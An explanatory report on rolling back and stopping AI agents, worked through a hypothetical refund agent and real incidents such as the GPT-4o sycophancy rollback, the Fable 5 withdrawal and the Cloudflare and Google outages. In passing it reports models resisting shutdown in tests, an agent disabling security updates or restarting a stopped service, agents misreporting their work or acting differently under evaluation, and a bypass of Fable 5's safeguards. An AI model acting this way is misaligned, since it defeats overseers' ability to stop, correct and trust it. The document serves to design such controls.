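An agent's behaviour depends on its model, prompt, retrieved documents, tools and harness code, and on the settings that control each of them. Different people may change these parts on different days, so returning only one of them to last week's version can create a combination that has never run before.

Teams usually fix this by recording the exact version of every part in a release and having the router select those versions as a set. The shop's record might list a model version, the prompt, the refund policy, the definitions of the lookup and payment tools, and the harness build. When the operator switches to last week's release, all of these change at once.

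Some data can't be rolled back with them. If the shop restored last week's order database, it would erase the record of every refund paid since then, and the agent might pay those refunds again. The shop has to keep its order and payment records current and make sure the older agent can read them. It is harder to decide whether to roll back policy documents. Last week's refund policy may match last week's prompt, but if the shop has since shortened its returns period, an agent using the old policy will approve claims that no longer qualify.

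Suppose an engineer renames the delivery date field in the order database, and the agent treats the empty date as a recent delivery. Rolling back to last week's model and prompt won't stop the wrong refunds, because they read the same database and make the same mistake. But when the refunds continue after the switch, the shop can at least infer that it should look at something the two versions share. To roll back properly, it would have to make the old field name available again.

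The earlier model may also no longer be available. The newsletter Claude Marketplaces reported that Anthropic was retiring two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, on 15 June 2026, after which requests to them would return errors. If a company's pinned release used either model, its fallback would have stopped working on that date.

The fallback model can be pinned too. If programmers let Anthropic choose it, the choice will follow the company's recommendations as they change, which saves upkeep but means a different model may answer next month. Naming a model keeps the fallback fixed, and Anthropic suggests doing this when the programmer has already tested that model with the application. Anthropic's system will reject a request in advance if a named fallback doesn't support a feature the request uses. This check catches incompatible formats, but the fallback could still make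 poor decisions about refunds.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI returned ChatGPT to an earlier version of GPT-4o after an update made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT was producing text in this case, so OpenAI had no unfinished payments to resolve.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a timetable of the release and rollback. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. After two days of monitoring, it was clear by Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, to reduce the harm quickly, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's message. On Monday it started a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

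| Step | When |
|---|---|
| Release of the update | Thursday 24 to Friday 25 April |
| Monitoring | The next two days |
| Change to the system prompt | Late Sunday 27 April |
| Start of the rollback | Monday 28 April |
| End of the rollback | About 24 hours later |

The incident lasted about five days from the first affected users to the end of the rollback, which took one day. OpenAI says it rolled back slowly to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. The prompt change was useful because it was faster, though OpenAI gives no measurement to support its claim that the change removed much of the harm. The change also left the suspect model in place, so OpenAI still had to replace the model.

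OpenAI rolled back before it fully understood the cause. It was still testing fixes when *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced that users were back on an earlier version. A few days later, OpenAI published its early assessment that the update's new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data had each looked beneficial alone but had combined badly. One of these changes rewarded the model during training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI also found that a user's stored memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad effect.

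If OpenAI's assessment is right, testing each part of a release separately wouldn't have been enough. It wouldn't be enough for a fallback either, so the safest version to return to is a complete set of parts that have already worked together in production.

The case also shows the limits of trying a release on a small share of traffic. OpenAI first gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because the other results were good. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, so the small trial was unlikely to catch the fault.

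### Anthropic's Fable 5, from diversion to redeployment

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that redirected some requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. The classifiers looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for signs of distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic told users whenever a request was redirected. It thought an answer from Opus would be far better for users than a refusal. It set the classifiers to err on the side of caution, and its early data showed redirection in fewer than 5% of sessions.

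Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic disputed the danger. In its own tests, weaker models, including Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities. Diverting such requests to Opus 4.8 therefore still lets users find those vulnerabilities and only blocks what Fable 5 can do that Opus 4.8 can't.

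The existing router couldn't carry out the order because it sorted requests by subject. Sorting by customer location wouldn't have been enough either, because the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It therefore withdrew both models from everyone. A refund shop would face the same difficulty if a fault affected only customers under 18 and the shop had never recorded customers' ages.

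Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and its other models stayed available, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. The withdrawal therefore took up to four hours and 40 minutes, including any time Anthropic spent deciding how to comply. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government had already called at 1 p.m. and given the company 90 minutes to take the models down.

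Claude Marketplaces reported that when Fable 5 became unavailable, new sessions went to the user's default model or to Opus 4.8, while programs that asked for Fable 5 by name got errors. Anthropic's announcements don't confirm this, but it fits the company's description of its fallback system, which acts only when a classifier declines a request. If a model is overloaded or its server fails, the program gets an error and has to find another model itself. This is inconvenient, but it keeps an agent from automatically switching to a model that nobody has tested it with. A business that relied on Anthropic's fallback system would still have needed a separate plan for losing Fable 5 altogether.

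Access came back in stages over nearly three weeks:

1. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations.
2. On 30 June the government lifted its controls on Fable 5.
3. On 1 July Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on its own services, with cloud platforms run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow as soon as possible. Subscribers on several plans could use it for up to half of their weekly allowance until 7 July.

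Before reopening Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier to catch the technique in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. The 99% figure is Anthropic's own and covers only one technique, so it is little evidence of how the classifier would handle others. Perez describes the reopening as done in steps that depended on evidence, and argues that existing rules on stopping AI barely address reopening.

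The new classifier also diverted more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic accepted these extra diversions in June and said it would keep refining its safeguards. In August it loosened a separate set of biology rules that had been in place since launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut biology-related diversions by about 85% in the company's tests, so Fable 5 itself could answer many more everyday questions about symptoms and lab results.

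## What has to be in place before an incident

The refund shop can block a tool or redirect its claims within minutes only if it has already built the controls and decided who may use them. Otherwise, staff will have to build the controls or argue about who may use them while the shop loses $160 a minute.

### Earlier guidance on preparing

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, drew up an early plan for restricting an AI model that customers were already using. They worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and wrote for the companies that develop the most capable models. Tests before a release miss some dangers, they argued, and new ones appear afterwards, for example when users connect a model to outside tools. They listed five kinds of correction:

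- blocking particular users, or serving only an approved list
- limiting how often people can use the model
- removing a capability or feature
- banning certain uses, such as high-stakes ones
- shutting the model down

O'Brien and colleagues' four phases (preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery) follow NIST's 2012 guide. They added a concern for customers who lose their own products when a developer withdraws the model underneath. Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot after 16 hours and Meta its Galactica model after three days, before many products depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues feared that developers would hesitate to withdraw a model once it was part of many other products. They wanted contracts to prepare customers for a withdrawal and to require fallback plans, especially in safety-critical uses.

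The plan works only while the developer controls access to the model, so it doesn't cover models that anyone can download. The refund shop, as the developer's customer, has to prepare both for faults in its own agent and for its supplier withdrawing the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

In a 2026 guide, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies recommended containing failures by having agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default, and by isolating agents from one another so that one failure doesn't spread. They recommended keeping earlier versions so that operators can roll an agent back to behaviour they know is good. They also advised organisations to write procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent, and to test both the procedures and the teams that will carry them out.

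The six agencies advise using agents only for low-risk tasks, and paying refunds without approval arguably isn't one. They set no target for how quickly a stop should take effect, so each organisation has to choose its own.

### Knowing which agents are running

Preparation starts with an inventory of every agent in production. The inventory should list each agent's owner, model and fallback, the systems that depend on its work, and the map of what it can reach. Without an inventory, the operator may stop too few agents. Suppose an engineer at the refund shop copied the agent last winter to test a holiday returns policy and never switched the copy off. The copy still pays a few claims from the queue. When the operator stops the agents everyone knows about, some wrong refunds continue, and the shop may conclude that its switch is broken.

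Inventories go out of date. The six agencies recommend regularly comparing the list with the agents that are actually running, and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't on it. Under that rule, the engineer's copy would have failed on its first refund, and somebody would have asked why. Other companies' records are useful for checking the list because they don't depend on what the shop's staff remember. For instance, the payment company can list every key that has requested a refund this month.

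Each agent also needs its own identity, with keys or certificates that no other agent shares. The shop can then tell which agent did what, and can cut off one agent without the others, though the cutoff takes effect only once that agent's tokens expire. If the checkout, the refund agent and a nightly retry job all use one payment key, the payment company's records will show only that the shop sent the refunds. The UK's NCSC also wants organisations to be able to trace each action to a particular system or user, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*.

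Giving an agent its own identity won't expose an intruder who acts through it. In one of the six agencies' scenarios, an intruder uses a procurement agent to change contracts and approve payments, and the log entries look legitimate because they carry a trusted agent's name. But investigators who know which agent made the payments have far less to search.

### A switch the agent can't reach

The kill switch must work without the agent's cooperation, because some models have resisted shutdown in tests (Gruetzemacher, 2026, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*). A line in the prompt telling the agent to stop when asked is therefore no substitute for a switch, and neither is a setting that the agent has permission to change.

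Agents that maintain computer systems need particular care. The six agencies give the example of an agent whose task is to maximise uptime and which disables security updates because they require restarts. With enough access, such an agent might also restart a service because it was down, even if an operator had just stopped it.

The switch should also work without a software release, in which engineers review, test and install new code. According to *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met*, a tianpan.co blog post, disabling an agent through a release takes minutes to tens of minutes, while disabling it with a typical flag takes seconds to a minute. At the refund shop, waiting ten minutes for a release would cost $1,600. The release system may also be unavailable, perhaps because of the same fault.

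The team also has to make sure the switch isn't deleted before an incident. *Kill Switches*, a customer guide from the monitoring company Datadog, includes a step for marking the switch's flag as permanent. Otherwise, the software may list the flag as stale, and a colleague could delete it because it hasn't been used.

The next requirement is a working fallback. Without one, an operator will be tempted to leave a faulty agent running while waiting for more evidence. A fallback that never receives traffic can break without anyone noticing. If the shop sent it 1 claim in 100 every day, or 12 an hour, it would soon find out if a password had expired or a supplier had retired the model. Such a small share won't test the fallback's capacity, which needs a separate test.

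### Who may stop the agent, and when

The shop has to name people who can stop the agent without asking for approval. Suppose wrong refunds begin on a Saturday afternoon and only the head of operations may order a stop. If she takes 40 minutes to answer her phone, the shop loses $6,400 waiting for approval of a stop that it could easily have reversed.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest considering shared authority, and give the example of the Andon cord, which lets any worker on a Toyota production line pause the line. Amazon has given its customer-support staff a similar power to flag a product or withdraw it from sale when customers report defects. O'Brien and colleagues also recommend deciding in advance who takes over when senior people are unavailable.

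The more people who can stop an agent, the more false stops there will be, so the number of people with that authority should depend on what a false stop would cost. The refund shop could let anyone on the support desk send claims to the fallback, since doing so costs about $24 a minute. Cancelling the payment key would put $1,500 a minute of checkout sales at risk, so the shop should let only two or three named people and their deputies do it. The shop should also promise in writing not to punish anyone for a false stop made in good faith. Otherwise, staff will probably phone a manager first, even if the policy lets them act alone.

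Fewer people should be able to restart the agent than to stop it. O'Brien and colleagues describe how drug companies paused COVID-19 trials after participants fell ill. Either the company or an independent safety board could pause a trial, but before it could restart, the board had to investigate and regulators had to review it. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials. A shop that uses an agent for refunds can require much less, such as approval from a second person who has seen the test results.

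People with authority also need written triggers that each specify a signal, a threshold and an action. For example, a trigger might require the support lead to block the refund tool if the agent pays out more in ten minutes than in any ten minutes of the past month. Without triggers, staff may spend the start of an incident debating whether the figures are bad enough to act on.

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate triggers with a model that could help people design biological weapons. If there is clear evidence that someone has used it to design a dangerous new pathogen, the developer calls an emergency meeting and decides to keep the model available only to safety-critical customers and move everyone else to the previous model. A meeting makes sense when withdrawing a model would disrupt many other companies. But the refund shop would lose $4,800 during a half-hour meeting, so its trigger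 should lead straight to the block.

Software can act on some triggers by itself. The six agencies recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. O'Brien and colleagues favour automation where people would be too slow, but want staff to be able to act even when the figures haven't crossed a threshold. For problems nobody has foreseen, they suggest general thresholds based on severity. The shop's payout trigger works this way, because it would respond to a bad release, a stolen key or a successful trick without anyone having to know which had happened. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), a later paper from the same institute, points out that all of this depends on continuous logging and monitoring.

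### Logs that survive the stop

Terminating an agent discards whatever the harness hasn't saved, and a hosting system may erase a machine's disk when it replaces the machine. So the harness should send each log entry to a separate system immediately. For each claim, the entries should show which version of the agent handled it, what the model requested, what the harness did, and what each tool returned.

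If the shop loses its logs after a 30-minute incident, the payment company can still say which refunds went out but not why. The agent will have decided 600 claims, about 60 of them wrongly. At 10 claims an hour per person, rechecking them all could take 60 staff hours. With the logs, an engineer might notice that the wrong refunds all had an empty delivery date and check only the claims without one.

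The agent also shouldn't be able to change the record of its own actions. In another of the six agencies' scenarios, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend running agents in isolated environments from which they can't write to the logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

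### When the switch's own service is unreachable

A flag usually sits in a separate service, and engineers have to decide in advance what the harness should do when it can't contact that service. Datadog advises leaving the feature on, so that a connection problem doesn't turn off something that works. Gruetzemacher recommends the opposite for circuit breakers, automatic controls that cut off AI systems that exceed safe limits. If something has compromised the breaker, the system should disconnect.

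Datadog is advising on ordinary software faults, while Gruetzemacher is planning for catastrophes in which no one controls the AI systems. A compromised breaker is also more alarming than an unreachable one, which may only have a network fault.

The right default for an agent depends on the chance that it is doing harm while the service is unreachable and on what each mistake would cost. The refund shop loses $160 a minute if it leaves a faulty agent on, and $24 a minute if it sends the claims to the fallback. Leaving the agent on is cheaper if the chance of a fault is below 24/160, or 15%. On an ordinary day the chance is far lower, so Datadog's advice suits the shop. If the agent could do $100,000 of damage a minute, the break-even chance would be about 1 in 4,000, and disconnecting would be the safer default.

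A fault is much more likely once somebody has tried to use the switch, so "on" is then the wrong default even for the refund agent. It can also undo a stop that has already worked. Suppose the operator turns off the refund tool, the flag service then fails, and one of the shop's servers restarts. The server has no stored value for the flag, so it uses the default and turns refunds back on. Each server should therefore save the last value it received and use it after a restart.

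Cloudflare, which protects websites and carries their traffic, chose a similar order for its own systems after two outages in 2025. Where possible, the systems now use the last known good configuration, which the company calls "fail stale". Where that isn't possible, its engineers have decided case by case whether to "fail open", which keeps traffic moving with reduced functionality, or "fail close", which refuses traffic.

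When the harness loses contact with the kill switch's service, the last known value helps only if the operator had already used the switch. Otherwise, the harness will keep running because the last value it received was "on". To limit this, the shop could let the harness run for ten minutes without contact and then send claims to the fallback, which would cap the loss from a faulty agent at $1,600. The time limit could be shorter for refunds than for order lookups.

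A time limit also helps against an intruder who blocks the service to keep the agent running. The intruder could exploit the limit to force the shop onto its fallback, but for most agents that is less harmful than leaving the agent running. If the shop has evidence of tampering, it should disconnect the agent without waiting for the limit.

### Google Cloud's red button

On 12 June 2025, Google Cloud had a worldwide outage in a system that already had a kill switch, which Google called a "red button". Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from an affected customer, reproduces Google's report.

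Two weeks before the outage, Google added a feature to the software that checks whether each request is authorised and within the customer's limits. Engineers released the feature one region at a time, but its faulty code ran only after a particular kind of policy change, so the gradual release never triggered it. On 12 June somebody entered such a change with some fields blank. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and the checking software crashed repeatedly in every region.

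| Time from the start | What happened |
|---|---|
| Within 2 minutes | Engineers began investigating |
| Within 10 minutes | They identified the cause and began preparing the red button |
| About 25 minutes | The red button was ready to roll out |
| Within 40 minutes | The rollout finished and regions began to recover |
| About 1 hour | Google posted its first public report |
| Up to about 2 hours 40 minutes | One of the largest regions recovered fully |

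Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes but needed about 30 more to prepare the switch and roll it out everywhere. The report doesn't explain why preparing the switch took about 15 minutes when it came with the code.

The button also turned off only one part of the code, so engineers had to know which part was failing before they could use it. They worked that out quickly, but finding the fault in an AI agent may take days, so a switch this narrow isn't enough on its own.

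The outage also took down Google's status page, and some customers lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud. A shop that keeps its agent, alarms and kill switch with one cloud company could lose all three at once. It should have at least one way to stop refunds from outside that company's cloud, such as a login to the payment company's website that works from a phone.

### Cloudflare's untested kill switch

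Six months later, Cloudflare caused an outage by using a kill switch. Cloudflare (2025) explains that on 5 December its engineers were increasing how much of each request its firewall could inspect. They wanted to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular framework for building websites. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Nobody needed it at the time and it didn't affect customers, so the engineers turned it off with the kill switch.

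The operators followed the written procedure, and the kill switch had helped end earlier incidents. But nobody had used it on this type of rule, which runs a second set of rules and then collects the results. The switch correctly skipped the rule, but later code still tried to read the results and failed because there were none. This bug had been in the software for years.

The change reached every server within seconds. Affected customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handled. Errors began at 08:47 UTC, and automatic alarms led the company to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and service was back to normal a minute later.

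A successful test of a kill switch on one part of a system proves little about the others. A shop whose agent handles refunds might have tested its switch on order lookups many times. Blocking the refund tool could still freeze every conversation if the harness waits after each refund call for a reply that never comes.

The engineers also had no urgent reason to turn off the testing tool everywhere at once. Routine changes can go out gradually, even if they use the same switch. In an emergency, the shop could try an untested stop on one server for 30 seconds before applying it to the rest, which would cost at most $80.

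An operator needs a way to reach the kill switch that doesn't depend on the failing system. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) says that security systems kept staff from the tools they needed in both of that year's outages, and that some internal systems depended on others that had failed. In the November outage, some customers couldn't log in to change their own settings because the login page used a Cloudflare product that was down. In the later outage, Cloudflare took 21 minutes after declaring an incident to reverse the change responsible.

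Cloudflare has since built backup ways for staff to access 18 key services. Previously, only a handful of people had emergency access, and they could use only some of the tools. The company also now releases most internal configuration changes gradually and checks for problems as they roll out. Cloudflare (2026) traces an outage in February 2026 to a change made as part of this repair programme. A kill switch is one of the few settings that may still have to reach every server at once, so its operators have to test it beforehand.

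### Rehearsing the stop

Homeland Security Newswire recommends that organisations run a stand-down drill before they give an agent access to any system. Somebody orders the agent to stop, and the organisation checks that the agent has stopped all activity and can no longer reach its systems. The drill has to include agents working as a team, since testing them one at a time can miss what they do together, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

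The drill should also time the stop, which tianpan.co recommends measuring from the moment someone presses the switch to the last request the agent serves. Many flag services check for updates only every 60 seconds, and a cache between the service and the application may hold an old copy for another 30 to 60 seconds. These are one blogger's estimates, but an operator can replace them with measurements from a single drill.

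The written instructions should include the measured stop time and what to do if the stop takes longer. In tianpan.co's example, staff expect the flag to work within 45 seconds and move to a stronger stop after 60. One team should be responsible for the stop time, because several teams usually run the systems that determine it, and each can slow the stop without noticing.

For an agent that moves money, shutdown time should be measured from the decision to stop it until the last in-flight payment clears. The shop can work out its time limit from the loss it will accept. If it will accept losing $480 after that decision, the last payment has to clear within three minutes.

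A stopped agent looks much like an idle one, so the shop should send test claims throughout the drill. It should also have a conversation open, a job waiting and a sub-agent running when the operator presses the switch. The shop should get its evidence from the payment company and the logs, because the six agencies warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation and may misreport what they have done.

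For a full stop, the shop could count the drill as a pass only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The last test refund clears within three minutes.
2. The payment company refuses the agent's credential when staff try to use it.
3. No sub-agent, queued job or scheduled task acts afterwards, for at least as long as the agent's longest-lasting token.
4. The fallback answers the test claims.
5. The logs are complete up to the stop.
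6. The person on duty carries out the stop from the written instructions, without help from the engineers who built the switch.

Datadog advises testing the switch first in staging, a copy of the system that real customers don't use. If the harness freezes when refunds are off, staff can discover it there safely. But the copy may have fewer servers, different keys and no real queue, so tianpan.co also recommends a drill in production every quarter, at a quiet time. Staff should compare each result with the last one and investigate if the stop has become slower, for example if it took 12 seconds before and now takes 47. If the shop receives 2 claims a minute overnight, a ten-minute drill would send only 20 customers to the fallback.

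People need practice too. Cloudflare ran exercises in small teams, then held a drill on 7 April 2026 in which more than 200 staff practised using its emergency access. The programme also trained the team that keeps customers informed during an outage. The refund shop can do this on a small scale by having a different person run each drill and occasionally making the head of operations unreachable by phone.

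## Deciding to contain before the cause is known

Suppose the refund agent sets off the shop's payout alarm and nobody knows why. The support lead can block refunds and send the claims to the fallback at once, or she can leave the agent running while an engineer looks for the cause. To stop the agent, she needs some evidence that it is doing harm, a fallback that can take over, and a point in the work where stopping won't cause further damage. She doesn't need to know the cause. Engineers have to find it to repair the agent, but they can usually look for it after the agent has stopped.

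### What waiting costs

The alarm takes ten minutes to go off. If the support lead takes three minutes to decide and two to operate the switch, and the last payments clear a minute later, the containment time is 16 minutes. At $160 a minute, the shop loses at most $2,560.

If the shop instead left the agent running during a two-day incident review, it would lose $460,800, assuming claims arrived at the same rate day and night. It could hold the same review with the agent stopped, and two days of extra staff for the fallback would cost $34,560.

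A company is more likely to make the mistake of waiting a little longer several times, because its engineers think they have nearly found the bug, than to choose a two-day wait. Each extra half hour costs $4,800, and nobody knows in advance how many there will be. In *Generic mitigations*, an article about website outages, Mace (2020) argues that teams can do little to speed up diagnosis, since they probably wouldn't have caused the problem if it were easy to find. She would rather judge a team by how soon it relieves the problem for users than by how soon it fixes the fault.

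### How sure the operator has to be

The alarm may be false, in which case the shop pays for a stop it didn't need. How likely a fault has to be before stopping is worthwhile depends on four other quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the alarm is real.
- *h* is the harm per minute if it is real.
- *c* is the cost of containment per minute.
- *F* is the fixed cost of containing at all, such as the work of switching over and back.
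- *T* is the number of minutes it takes to find out whether the alarm is real.

If the shop leaves the agent running while it investigates, its expected loss is *phT*. If it contains the agent first, it pays *cT* + *F* whether the alarm is real or not. Containing first is cheaper when *phT* is greater than *cT* + *F*. Dividing both sides by *hT* gives the threshold:

*p* > *c*/*h* + *F*/(*hT*)

The cause of the fault doesn't appear anywhere in this formula.

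For the refund agent, *h* is $160 and *F* might be $300. The fallback costs $24 a minute, but half of that comes from mistakes by last week's version of the agent, and a healthy new version would make about as many. A false stop adds only the $12 a minute that the shop pays its staff, so *c* is $12. If the investigation takes 30 minutes, the threshold is 12/160 + 300/(160 × 30), or 13.8%. Setting *c* to the full $24 would raise the threshold to 21.3%.

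| How the shop contains the agent | Investigation | Contain if the chance of a fault is above |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback, $12 a minute | 5 minutes | 45.0% |
| Fallback, $12 a minute | 30 minutes | 13.8% |
| Fallback, $12 a minute | 120 minutes | 9.1% |
| Full halt, $60 a minute | 30 minutes | 43.8% |
| Full halt, $60 a minute | 120 minutes | 39.1% |

The threshold falls as the investigation gets longer, because the fixed cost matters less. If a five-minute check will settle the question, the support lead can reasonably check first unless a fault is about as likely as not. Because the check could take thirty minutes instead of five, she should set a time limit before she starts and stop the agent if she has no answer by then.

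Stopping the agent also hurts customers, most of whom were getting correct decisions, and the formula counts this harm in *c*. The $60 in the table assumes that the shop has no fallback and that each of the 20 claims held up every minute costs it $3 in repeat calls and lost goodwill. For a two-hour investigation, this cost raises the threshold from 9.1% to 39.1%, so a shop without a fallback needs much stronger evidence of a fault before it stops the agent. If halting an agent did more harm per minute than the fault, as it might on an emergency phone line, *c*/*h* would be above 1 and even certainty that there was a fault wouldn't justify a full halt. The operator would need a narrower stop or a better fallback.

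A team can estimate *p* from its past alarms. If 3 of the shop's last 20 alarms were real, *p* is 15%, which is just enough to justify the fallback during a half-hour investigation. A new release that morning would raise the estimate, and a news report about faulty coffee grinders would lower it. The estimate can be rough, since the decision depends only on whether it is above the threshold.

Some alarms are far more reliable. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents in Microsoft's services for building on and running AI models, and found that 11.0% of those reported by automated monitors were false alarms. With an alarm that accurate, *p* would be 89%, high enough to justify even a full halt. The figure comes from one company, and a new alarm on a refund agent could easily be less accurate.

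Too many false stops can still make early containment a bad policy. A false stop lasting 30 minutes costs the shop $660. A real one also costs $660 but prevents $4,800 in wrong refunds, so the shop breaks even at about six false stops for every real one. The formula also omits the slower effects of false alarms, which Chen and colleagues point out delay the response to real incidents by giving engineers needless investigations. Staff may also start to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong.

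The shop can make the alarm more accurate or the stop cheaper. One of Microsoft's monitors reports an incident when more than 4% of requests fail over an hour. Chen and colleagues note that a lower limit or a shorter period would make it more sensitive but could add false alarms. Cutting the fixed cost makes each false stop less expensive. If the shop automated the switchover and reduced *F* to $50, its 30-minute threshold would fall to 8.5%. Mace wants operators to have panic buttons they feel comfortable using at the slightest suspicion, which makes sense only if pressing one costs that little.

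### When the formula needs adjusting

The formula uses a steady rate of harm, but the rate often rises, for example when customers tell each other that the shop is paying every claim. If the loss averaged $320 a minute over the half hour, the threshold would halve to 6.9%.

It also assumes that the stop works. If the shop thinks its stop has only a 50% chance of ending the harm, containment prevents half as much loss on average, and the threshold doubles to 27.5%. An operator with a well-rehearsed stop can therefore act on weaker evidence.

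A third assumption is that the investigation takes equally long whether or not the agent is stopped. Some faults show up only while the agent is working, so stopping it could slow the engineers down. But they can often reproduce such a fault by giving a copy of the agent old claims and a payment tool that sends no money.

Irreversible harm changes the result much more than any of these. The shop can ask a customer to return a wrong refund, but it can't recover order records that an agent has deleted along with their backups. Suppose losing those records would cost $2 million and, if the alarm is real, there is a 5% chance of losing them within the half hour. That adds $100,000 to the expected harm and lowers the threshold from 13.8% to about 0.6%. The shop should then stop the agent on almost any credible sign of trouble.

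Stopping can be irreversible too. An agent stopped halfway through moving records between databases might leave both copies incomplete. The safest place to stop may be the end of the current batch, provided the agent isn't already damaging the records it moves. Engineers need to mark safe stopping points beforehand, because an operator responding to an alarm can't work them out from the code.

### How engineers handle ordinary outages

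Engineers who run large online services already treat stopping the harm and finding the cause as separate jobs. Increment's *What happens when the pager goes off?* describes a routine in which they reduce the effect on customers before looking for the root cause.

Mace's "generic mitigations" are measures that help in many kinds of outage and that an operator can use without fully understanding the problem. Her examples include returning to an earlier version, moving traffic elsewhere, blocking a troublesome user and isolating a faulty part of the system. But the operator still has to know roughly what kind of failure it is. In one of her examples, an engineer moves traffic away from a server failing after a bad release, then sees the same errors 30 minutes later when the next server receives the release. The refund shop needs to know about as much to choose the scope of a stop.

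Two studies of Microsoft's services show how often engineers end an incident without repairing its cause. *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) analysed severe incidents in a large cloud service. The figures below for that study come from Satarin (2023), who presented it in a talk of the same name and gave the sample as 152 incidents in Microsoft Teams. Chen and colleagues' newer study covers incidents in generative-AI services from June 2020 to February 2024.

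| How the incident ended | Teams | Generative-AI services |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | 22.4% | 15.2% |
| Infrastructure change, such as adding or restarting servers | 21.1% | 12.1% |
| Action by a customer or another company | 15.8% | 10.0% |
| Configuration fix | 13.2% | 13.0% |
| Improvised measures | 11.8% | 22.4% |
| Code fix | 7.9% | 7.6% |
| The service recovered without a fix | 7.9% | 19.7% |

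In both studies, about 79% of incidents ended without a fix to code or configuration. That share includes many incidents that no bug had caused, so it doesn't mean that engineers worked around 79% of bugs. Code bugs caused 27.0% of the Teams incidents and 21.5% of the generative-AI ones, roughly three times the share that ended with a code fix. When a faulty configuration caused a Teams incident, engineers rolled it back in 47% of cases and corrected it in 21%. Rolling back was significantly faster than repairing code or configuration by hand.

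These figures are good evidence that operators can end harm before repairing its cause, but weaker evidence that they can do so before knowing the cause. An engineer who rolls back a release may already have traced the fault to it. Some infrastructure changes, such as replacing a worn-out processor, are themselves repairs.

Chen and colleagues explain that engineers don't always know the root cause of these incidents, so they improvise measures to deal with the symptom first. When a malicious user got around a limit on request size, for example, engineers identified and blocked the user, then turned on a check that enforced the limit. In another incident, a single customer was overloading the service, so engineers temporarily restricted how often that customer could send requests.

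Finding the cause does not guarantee a quick stop either. According to Satarin, poor documentation, weak procedures or manual release steps prolonged 30% of the Teams incidents after engineers had found the root cause. Complex root causes delayed only 7.2%, although the reason for any delay was unclear in more than a quarter of incidents.

Faults seem harder to diagnose in AI services than in other services. A model may produce nonsense because of a faulty processor, a wrong setting, a bug or a customer's misuse, and engineers may not be able to tell which from the output. Chen and colleagues give this as one reason generative-AI incidents took about 1.7 times as long to bring under control as incidents in Microsoft's other services. The longer an investigation takes, the stronger the case for containing the fault before its cause is known.

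None of this helps until someone notices the harm. People rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the generative-AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in other services. In 14.5% of the severe AI incidents, the service appeared to be working but returned bad content or filtered it wrongly, and users often discovered the problem. The refund agent's fault is similar because each wrong payment goes through without raising an error.

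The shop should therefore treat a complaint from a customer or a worried employee as evidence for stopping the agent. In Chen and colleagues' study, reports from people had a false-alarm rate of 6.6%, lower than that of the monitors. Staff can also check decisions at random. If 1 decision in 10 is a wrong refund, checking 20 gives an 88% chance of finding at least one. This takes two hours at the staff's usual pace, so it works better as a daily check than in an emergency.

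### Knight Capital's mistaken rollback

The American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012, when a faulty trading system ran for about 45 minutes. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), Knight had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed the eighth, which still contained a function that Knight had stopped using years earlier.

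When the market opened, customers' orders reactivated the old function on that server. The function no longer tracked which orders it had completed, so it kept buying and selling. The system sent millions of orders and made more than 4 million trades in response to 212 customer orders.

Senior staff saw a large volume of unexpected trades building up at the opening but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. Knight relied mainly on its technology team to find the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers then began running the old function too, which made the problem worse.

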